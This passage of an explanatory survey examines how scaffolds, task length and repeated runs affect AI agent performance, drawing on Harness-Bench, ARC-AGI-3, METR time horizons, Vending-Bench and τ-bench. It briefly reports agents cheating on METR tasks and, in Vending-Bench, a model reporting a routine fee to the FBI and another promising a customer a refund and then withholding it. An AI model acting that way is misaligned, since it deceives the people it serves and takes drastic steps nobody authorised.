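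Some researchers have compared the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of changing the model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, used results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both accuracy and cost. They began with a regression of the form

log-odds of success = *a* + *b* · log(price) + benchmark effect

which explained about 52% of the variation in scores, after an adjustment for the number of variables. They then added either a term for each model or a term for each scaffold. The scaffold terms explained more of the remaining variation.

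This does not mean that scaffolds contribute more to an agent's ability. More capable models usually cost more, so a regression that holds price constant attributes some of their advantage to price. That may suit a company with a fixed budget, but not someone asking how much ability lies in the weights. Most scaffolds on the leaderboard also ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to distinguish an effective scaffold from an easy test, even when the regression includes a term for each benchmark.

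Gundlach and colleagues found that, in the most extreme cases, a scaffold designed for a particular benchmark matched the accuracy of the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold at about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds in these cases reduces the price as much as roughly two years of progress in models. These savings were not typical. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the leaderboard's own paper, reports that the general-purpose scaffold cost less in 20 of 24 comparisons, though it was substantially less accurate.

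Other estimates put the effects of scaffold and model closer together, or find that the model matters more. In public SWE-bench results, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median range of 15.6 points between scaffolds running the same model and 12.0 points between models in the same scaffold. The paper warns that both figures also reflect the teams' effort and their tuning of model and scaffold together. *MASEval* (2026) found that the choice of agent framework mattered about as much as the choice of model among models of similar capability. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that the model mattered more than the agent design in Exgentic, a comparison of five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks.

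All these ratios depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers included. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* attributes 32% of the variation in its results to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold. The model's share is small because the three models were similar in strength. Adding a much weaker model would have raised that share, even with the same scaffolds.

An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, deals with this by splitting the variation in scores into parts for the model, the scaffold, the interaction between them, and repeated runs. It then defines

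scaffold share = (SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T

where SS_H is the variation due to the scaffolds' average effects, SS_MH the variation due to the interaction, and SS_T the total. Suppose one model scores 70 in scaffold X and 50 in scaffold Y, and another scores 50 in X and 70 in Y. Both scaffolds average 60, so SS_H is zero. Yet each model moves 20 points when its scaffold changes, and the scaffold share is 100%.

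Changing the scaffold can reorder a leaderboard. When Gundlach and colleagues compared two scaffolds on GAIA, any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order, barely better than random. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the order hardly changed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed 22 benchmarks and also found that scaffold effects vary substantially between evaluations.

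### Seven products and ten models

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial and open-source scaffolds on office work, software tasks and similar jobs. Its first version used 106 tasks, eight models and six scaffolds. Greyling's *Agent = Model + Harness* reports an often-quoted result from that version, in which average scores ranged from 52.4 in the scaffold OpenClaw to 76.2 in Nanobot with the same tasks and models.

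The revised version, with 300 tasks, ten models and seven scaffolds, does not support this range. Its averages run from 59.7 to 66.3, and Nanobot has moved from the top to the bottom. OpenClaw scores 65.5, less than a point behind the leader, OpenCode. The tasks, models and scaffolds all changed between the versions, so it is unclear which change caused the reversal, but the 23.8-point difference between the two scaffolds was not stable.

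Individual models were more sensitive to the choice of scaffold than the averages suggest. On the 274 tasks that did not involve images or other media, nine of the ten models had gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points between their best and worst scaffolds. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, partly because it had trouble with an unfamiliar set of tools. It kept trying to call a file-reading tool that OpenCode provides and Goose does not. In the 261 inspected Goose runs, it called unavailable tools 69 times, nearly always to read a file. The other models read files through Goose's command line.

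Chance widens the measured gap between the best and worst of seven scaffolds. If all seven were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 5.4 points on average. With three scaffolds, they would differ by about 3.4. Yao, Tan and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and scaffold only once, so the actual error is unknown.

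But they did test whether matching scaffolds to models improves results on new tasks. They chose the best scaffold for each model on one set of tasks, then compared it with a single shared scaffold on other tasks. The average score changed by no more than 0.14 points, and the share of tasks completed perfectly rose by about 2.5 to 2.7 points. A company choosing a scaffold could therefore expect much less benefit than the gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points suggest.

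### What the model gets to keep

A scaffold can still make a large difference to a model's score without planning or checking anything for it. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games whose rules they have to discover. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, compares the performance of OpenAI's newest model at the time in two scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 in the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 in the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

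Astra seems to have lost a lot when it had to rely on its notes. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, it scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. On cases it solved in both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter. A model that forgets what it has worked out must work it out again, which would explain why Astra used fewer tokens in the scaffold where it also scored higher.

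OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled with retained reasoning and compaction. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official scaffold, but Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

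By the working definition, Astra has largely internalised the skill of discovering rules and acting on them, as long as it keeps its earlier reasoning. It has internalised note-keeping less fully. It lost 37 points without its other records, while a player who took perfect notes would have lost little. OpenAI may have trained the model with its earlier reasoning available, in which case training would have done little to teach it to write everything down.

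More memory does not always help. *FromPitch2Board* (2026) tested agents on managing a football club over a long period. Claude Code, Codex and Pi all did better than a scaffold that stored nothing between decisions, by 0.18 to 0.48 standardised units, while switching between a smaller and a larger model made almost no difference. But Claude Code did no better when it kept the same session going than when it started afresh, and its results as a manager were somewhat worse, though that difference could be chance. This may be because a manager can see most of what matters in the current squad and results, whereas a player in ARC-AGI-3 has to remember the rules it has discovered.

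A scaffold can also discard information the model still needs. Yao, Tan and colleagues found that in 38 of 237 runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Nanobot, compaction replaced tool results before they reached the model. One agent repeatedly read small pieces of the same files and did not begin its repair until its 46th request. Hu and colleagues' context compression cut token use by more than half but lowered scores, apparently because it removed requirements that the model needed later.

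### Why the results differ

The choice of baseline has the largest effect on how much a model appears to depend on its scaffold. In *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.1 running in OpenClaw solved 19.1% of software repair tasks when a minimal adapter connected the scaffold to the benchmark, and 73.4% with a full adapter. This 54-point difference is weak evidence about whether the model has internalised planning or debugging, because the minimal adapter evidently stopped it from delivering work it was able to do. METR's ReAct loop, by contrast, was an adequate baseline, and Claude Code did not improve on it.

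The type of task also matters. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were almost unaffected by the scaffold when repairing software in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, but their scores had gaps of 8.5 and 9.5 points between scaffolds on the broader work in *Harness-Bench*. Software repair usually means changing a few files and running tests, and developers have trained models on it intensively. Office tasks have more details that are easy to miss. In one policy review, 64 of 70 combinations of model and scaffold got the main rulings right, but 21 of those 64 left out an exception they were required to cite. *Harness-Bench* also compared more scaffolds, which by itself widens the gaps.

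On easy tasks, a ceiling can hide whatever the scaffold contributes, so the caution about log-odds applies to gaps in percentage points. At GAIA's second level, Gemini and GPT-5.5 correctly answered every question that came with a document in the plain loop, so a plan could not have raised their scores on those questions. Starace had predicted that planning would help most with such files, but his data could not show this for these models.

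Small samples can also produce large gaps between scaffolds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 40% to 67% across scaffolds, a difference of only four tasks, and none of the models showed a statistically significant gap. Repeating a run in the same scaffold could change the score by 13 percentage points.

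Whether models perform better in their own developer's scaffold is harder to assess. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. They suggest that Anthropic may train its models in Claude Code and adjust the product to suit them, but say they cannot confirm this from their data. METR found no such advantage for Opus 4.5. In *Harness-Bench*, all three GPT-5.6 models scored slightly lower in OpenAI's Codex than in Claude Code on the general tasks, but higher on the 26 tasks with images and other media. If the models have adapted to their developer's scaffold, the benefit seems limited to some kinds of work.

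### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

On software repair, newer models mostly gain less from an elaborate scaffold than older ones did. Hu and colleagues collected public results on SWE-bench Verified and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% with mini-SWE-agent and 66.4% with OpenHands, while its successor scored 64.9% and 70.4%. The gain also fell in log-odds, from 0.57 to 0.25, so scores nearing 100% do not explain the decline. In the researchers' own tests on 300 harder repairs, OpenCode's advantage over a plain loop shrank from 6 points for the oldest Qwen model to 2.67 for the newest, a difference of ten tasks. Among DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, helped the middle ones most, and gave the strongest only 0.6 points.

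The pattern was reversed on ProgramBench. OpenCode did not consistently help the weaker models, but it raised the newest Qwen model from 42.9% to 51.7% and the newest DeepSeek model from 45.1% to 52.5%. Hu and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can make use of a complex scaffold. Starace's results for Opus 4.7 on the harder GAIA questions are consistent with that conclusion.

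*Harness-Bench* supports both patterns, depending on the standard of success. Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76). GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, which varied little, but the share of tasks it completed perfectly ranged from 23% in Claude Code to 32% in the Hermes scaffold. A strong model can apparently do most of a task in any reasonable scaffold, but whether it gets the last details right still depends on the scaffold.

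The Anthropic engineer saw a similar boundary between work that Opus 4.6 did reliably alone and work for which it still needed an evaluator. He expects useful scaffolds to change rather than become fewer as models improve, because developers will attempt harder tasks. A benchmark with fixed tasks will tend to show less dependence on scaffolds as models master those tasks, even if users have moved on to work where a planner or evaluator still helps.

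## How long can a model keep a task on course?

Harder tasks are often longer, and a model can fail a long task even if it can do each part. Some arithmetic helps show how much of this failure comes from length alone.

### Small errors over many steps

McAteer's calculation for a 20-step task also works in reverse, to show how long a task a model can complete. A model that gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake completes *H* steps with probability *p*^*H*. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for *H* gives

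*H*ₛ = ln *s* / ln *p*

which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call the horizon length. At a success rate of 50%, a model with 99% accuracy per step can complete about 69 steps, and a model with 99.9% accuracy about 693. If moving the 40 invoicing files to the new tax library takes 200 steps, the first model gets through it without a mistake 13% of the time and the second 82%.

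When per-step accuracy *p* is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete half the time. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions. Sinha and colleagues argue that such benchmarks can therefore make progress on long tasks look slower than it is.

The formula assumes that steps are independent and equally difficult, and neither is true of most work. Opening a file is easier than deciding how an old invoice should round its tax, and a wrong rounding decision will affect every later file. Accuracy may also change as the context fills up.

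The assumption that mistakes are never repaired probably distorts the result most. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage. Its horizon is then about 693 steps, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and repaired none. In the invoicing job, much of this repair depends on running the tests, which either the model or the scaffold can start.

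### Following a plan that someone else supplies

A model may lose its way on a long task because its plan was bad, it lacked some fact, or it carried out a good plan badly. To isolate the third cause, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. The plan was supplied one word per turn, and the model had to look up the word's number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If the total was 57 and the next word stood for −64, the right answer was −7.

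One study tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. That corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, so near-perfect performance on the first turn was a poor guide to the rest.

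Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge. The researchers also tested parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two given numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The models could do each operation but had trouble keeping the total correct while doing something else, which is a very simple failure of coherence.

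### When a model reads its own mistakes

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as runs went on. This might be because the context gets longer, or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They marked an answer as right if it updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error didn't automatically make later answers count as wrong.

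Even with an error-free history, most models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. The drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, remained almost perfect. But the more errors the researchers put into the history, the less accurate the models became, and increasing model size did not fix this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. One possible explanation is that language models first learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

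Self-conditioning cannot explain why Qwen3-32B failed within 15 turns, because the horizon length ends at the first mistake, and until then the model's history contains no mistakes to imitate. In most real jobs, though, an agent carries on after a mistake and has a chance to correct it, and self-conditioning makes a correction less likely.

Ordinary agent benchmarks also provide some evidence of self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs, looking for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake or judged their progress by their own faulty notes. They estimate that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are judgements based on other people's annotations, and an agent may repeat a mistake only because it has found no better option. Either explanation would fit the ReAct agents of 2022,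 which kept repeating their previous thoughts and actions.

A scaffold can reduce the problem by hiding earlier turns from the model. When a model could see only its most recent turns, it kept going for longer. Nothing is lost in this task, because the latest total contains everything the model needs. In the invoicing job, hiding earlier turns would also remove the instruction to leave old invoices alone, unless the scaffold preserved it somewhere else.

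### What reasoning before answering changed

The version of Qwen3 that reasons before each answer showed no self-conditioning. Its accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every answer in its history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to give the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have helped the model treat each turn separately. The experiment does not show which of the two was responsible.

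Prompting for reasoning was less effective. Gemma3 models told to think step by step still became less accurate when their history contained errors, though that history was artificial, and the researchers warn that such histories are hard to make realistic. The researchers also prompted models to check the previous total before continuing. This helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks filled the context window and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Self-Refine had a similar difficulty on a larger scale, because a model's judgement limited how well it could review its own work.

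Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in one go. The researchers gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These models date from 2025, and their successors presumably do better.

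A coding agent today would write a three-line program to add the numbers. The result still matters for steps that a program can't easily take over, such as remembering why an earlier approach failed. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for keeping real work on course.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Their paper is partly a reply to *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles that can be lengthened without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to zero. The Apple team took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' ability to reason.

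The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the task. A model that made each move with 99.9% accuracy and corrected no mistakes would solve the puzzle 88% of the time with seven discs (127 moves), 36% with ten (1,023 moves) and 2% with twelve (4,095 moves). Its accuracy per move would stay the same, but a plot of its success rate against the number of discs would look like a sudden collapse. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models followed the correct plan for many steps at first, which suggests that they had the right plan but failed to carry it out.

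The Apple team's own results give this some support. When they gave the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, performance collapsed at about the same point as without it. If the models had mainly lacked a plan, the algorithm should have helped. The Apple team concluded instead that models are bad even at following explicit steps. The two sides therefore agree on much of what happened but disagree about whether reliable execution is part of reasoning.

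But length doesn't explain every result in the Apple paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution, usually after about four moves. Small errors adding up over many moves cannot explain that. The model may have seen many more examples of the Tower of Hanoi in training, or it may have been unable to plan the crossing. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, which a constant chance of error on each move would not predict. Critics added that some of the larger river crossings had no solution and that the longest answers hit output limits. Execution errors explain the Tower of Hanoi results fairly well, but planning failures may explain some of the results on other puzzles.

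### How METR measures a time horizon

The length of a puzzle can be counted in steps, but repairing a web server has no clear number of steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the rest, it uses estimates or times from quality checks.

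METR then runs an agent six times on each task, looks for runs in which the agent cheated (which can change the result considerably), and fits a curve to the successes and failures. The curve can be written as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the human time for the task and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, because at *t* = *h* the formula gives 50%. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR also reports the shorter horizon at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

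METR stresses that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work unattended. It adds that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. OpenAI's day-long runs with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are therefore compatible with that model's time horizon of under three hours.

METR also doesn't count a task as long just because it contains many separate pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task in its suite is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they tried before. Much of the 40-file job would count as short by this standard. An agent that lost track of which files it had converted would fail that job, but METR's measure only partly captures this kind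 of failure.

### The series and its ceiling

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Lee (2026) gives rounded values for several well-known models in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
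|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last value is much less certain than the others, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left that could set an upper limit. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

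METR (2026) had anticipated this and in January enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, raising the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated. Near the ceiling, horizon estimates also become sensitive to the analyst's choices. A correction to the statistical model, which METR (2026) explained in March, cut the horizons of recent language models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on older ones.

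In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's evaluations of abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

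Even in the well-measured part of the series, the rapid early growth overstates how much the models improved, according to Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes were almost as difficult for AI as those taking 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

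### Benchmark hours and working hours

METR's tasks are also more forgiving than most jobs. According to METR's own list of the differences, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*, very few of the tasks punish mistakes and none involve other agents. An agent that can retry after a failure only has to fix its errors eventually, but if it sends a customer a wrong invoice, it may not get a second attempt. Witkin concludes that the benchmark tells us almost nothing of substance, which seems too strong, since it separates models of different generations so clearly.

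Companies have begun to publish figures for their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents at the company completed research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably no more than about three hours in October, whereas METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February.

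Naam uses data of this kind in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. The gap is real, but the two sets of hours are not quite comparable. METR's human testers come to each task without background knowledge, like a new contractor. A researcher who knows the project might work much faster, so a company might record two hours for a task that METR would count as eight. Length is also only part of the difficulty. In OpenAI's figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

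### Is the risk of failure constant?

If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its success rate would fall like the quantity of a radioactive substance. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), drawing on METR's data. With a half-life of *h*, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

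This is the step formula with human minutes in place of steps. Ord suggested that it would hold if a long task consisted of many parts and failing any one of them meant failing the task. A model with a half-life of two hours would complete 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. METR's curve, with β equal to 1, gives 20% for eight-hour tasks. The two curves are close for short tasks and diverge for long ones, where METR has the least data. Ord presented constant risk as a simple model that fitted fairly well. He also noticed that human success declined more slowly than a constant risk would imply, perhaps because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

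More recent results do not fit a single half-life very well. Ord's formula implies that doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so the formula predicts that they would complete about 21% of tasks twice as long, but they completed 35%. In March the formula would have predicted 5%, and the actual figure was 13%. The tasks in the two groups may differ in kind, and the times are estimates, but the prediction was too low both times. Fithian's flat stretch is also hard to reconcile with a constant risk of failure, under which a model that completed 97% of two-minute tasks would complete only 63% of 30-minute ones.

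METR ran GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to the length at which it succeeds about half the time. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had carried the same 50% chance of failure, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six runs on only about one task in 64. This suggests that success depended much more on the task than on bad luck along the way.

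When tasks differ this much, the average success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer than any single half-life predicts. Suppose half the tasks suit a model and have a half-life of 16 hours, the other half have a half-life of one hour, and each kind obeys Ord's law. The model will complete 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. Someone who saw only the one-hour figure and assumed constant risk would predict 28% for four-hour tasks and less than 1% for 16-hour tasks.

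The risk can also change within a run. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, it rose as the run went on, at least when the model worked without reasoning. But an agent that has explored a codebase and set up its tests may face a lower risk in the second hour than in the first. METR's curves give little evidence on this, because they record whether each run succeeded and not when it went wrong. A company deciding what to delegate would find it more useful to know which tasks a model reliably completes than its average half-life.

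### Running a vending machine

Simulations of extended work give a better view of how runs go wrong. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had agents run a vending machine business that began with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. An agent had to find suppliers by email, order goods, stock the machine and set prices. Each task is easy, but a run could use more than 20 million tokens. The agent saw only a limited stretch of its recent history, so it had to keep anything older in notes or a database.

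Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of about $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one human player. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Every model failed in some runs. Often the model had made a small mistake, such as believing that an order had already arrived, and based everything it did afterwards on that belief. In one run, Sonnet decided that the business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

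These breakdowns did not cluster around when the context window filled up, so running out of memory was probably not the main cause. They look more like self-conditioning or a failure to check a belief against the world. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, the models made few mistakes per step but corrected too few of them.

Andon Labs later introduced Vending-Bench 2, which simulates a full year and includes suppliers who overcharge or fail to deliver. Gemini 3 Pro ended with an average balance of about $5,478 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,018 in February 2026, both far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good strategy would earn. A higher balance shows that a model kept the business going, but models can also raise their balance through hard bargaining or even dishonesty. For example, Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send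 it, which saved money but was unrelated to coherence.

### What models chose to write down

A model that works beyond its context window depends on its own notes. Anthropic has compared the notes that two of its models kept while playing Pokémon. One of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used its memory folder as a transcript of what characters in the game said. By step 14,000 it had got no further than the game's second town and had created 31 files, two of which contained almost the same notes on caterpillar Pokémon.

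At the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had 10 files sorted into folders and had won three gym badges, which mark progress through the game. One file listed lessons from the model's failures. It recorded how to beat an opponent that put the model's Pokémon to sleep, that the bag holds 20 items, and that a particular wall was solid along its whole length. The note about the wall would save the model from testing it again if it forgot.

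The better notes probably helped Opus progress, but the comparison does not show how much. Opus may also have played better from moment to moment, and a player who gets further has more worth writing down. Swapping the folders would help test this. If Sonnet played much better with Opus's notes, its main weakness would have been deciding what to record.

Results from web research give somewhat stronger evidence, because Anthropic used the same setup for each model. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, it let models continue past their context window by summarising their work. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% however much room it had to continue, which suggests that it could not carry forward enough for the extra work to help. Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%, though some of the difference is due to their being better at searching. Since the scaffold only provided the opportunity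 to summarise, the improvement in using it came largely from the models.

### Long coding projects

The longest tasks that agents have completed are mostly in software. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. Epoch believes this would take a human engineer weeks, far longer than the 12 hours that METR estimated for the same model.

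Part of the explanation is that progress is unusually easy to check when copying an existing program. The original shows what the new version should do, so an agent can compare the two to see whether it has gone off course. The same applies to translating a program from one language to another, as in the July 2026 port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, to Rust. A compiler rejects many kinds of mistake immediately, existing tests catch others, and the files show what is finished, so an agent that has forgotten nearly everything can still work out where to resume.

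Such projects therefore show that a model and its surroundings together can stay on course for a very long time, but not how long the model would last if nobody had written the tests or if the agent had to remember to run them. Having the original program at hand doesn't ensure that an agent will use it, since the plain-loop agent in Hu and colleagues' tests barely tried the calendar program it was copying.

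## Does a model carry out the same procedure reliably every time?

An agent that has moved all 40 invoicing files to the new tax library may fail at the same job the next day, with the same files and instructions. Before a company hands the job over, it needs to know how often the agent fails, and it cannot learn that from a single run.

### Once in eight attempts, or eight out of eight

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all *k*. If *p* is the agent's success rate on a given task and the attempts are independent, then

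pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^k = average over tasks of *p*^*k*

Pass@k suits work where failed attempts can be identified and discarded, such as searching for a proof that a program can check, while pass^k suits work where every attempt counts, such as paying refunds to customers.

The table shows three imaginary agents that all succeed 90% of the time on average.

| Success rate on individual tasks | pass@8 | pass^8 |
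|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | about 100% | 43% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | about 100% | 58% |
| 100% on nine-tenths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% |

The average success rate does not show how these agents differ. The first might fail any task on any day. The second is reliable on half the tasks and unreliable on the other half, so a company could let it do the reliable half unsupervised and check its work on the rest. The third always succeeds or always fails at a given task, so a person could take over the tasks it fails.

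*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts a customer-service benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the average success rate to isolate consistency. At *k* = 8, this ratio is 0.48 for the first agent, 0.65 for the second and 1 for the third.

### Customer-service agents

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k and a benchmark of customer-service conversations. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, follows a written policy, and uses tools to look up and change records. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, succeeded on fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

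Later versions have added telecom support, banking and voice calls. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, also reports pass^k on an offshoot called τ-trait, which gives the simulated customers different personalities.

Some of the variation between runs comes from the customer. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) points out that both the customer's messages and the agent's replies can change from one run to the next. An agent may fail the second time because the customer gave the booking number later or described the problem differently. Real customers vary too, so repeated runs are a fair test of a product, but they don't show how consistent the agent would be if everything around it stayed the same.

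A correct database also does not prove that the agent followed the procedure. An agent that skips the identity check but refunds the right amount to the right person still passes.

### Five runs of every task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) examined the runs as well as their results. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were general-assistant questions from GAIA and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, and each model attempted every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. Even at zero, tiny differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic can make two runs diverge.

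They score the outcome consistency of a task as (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

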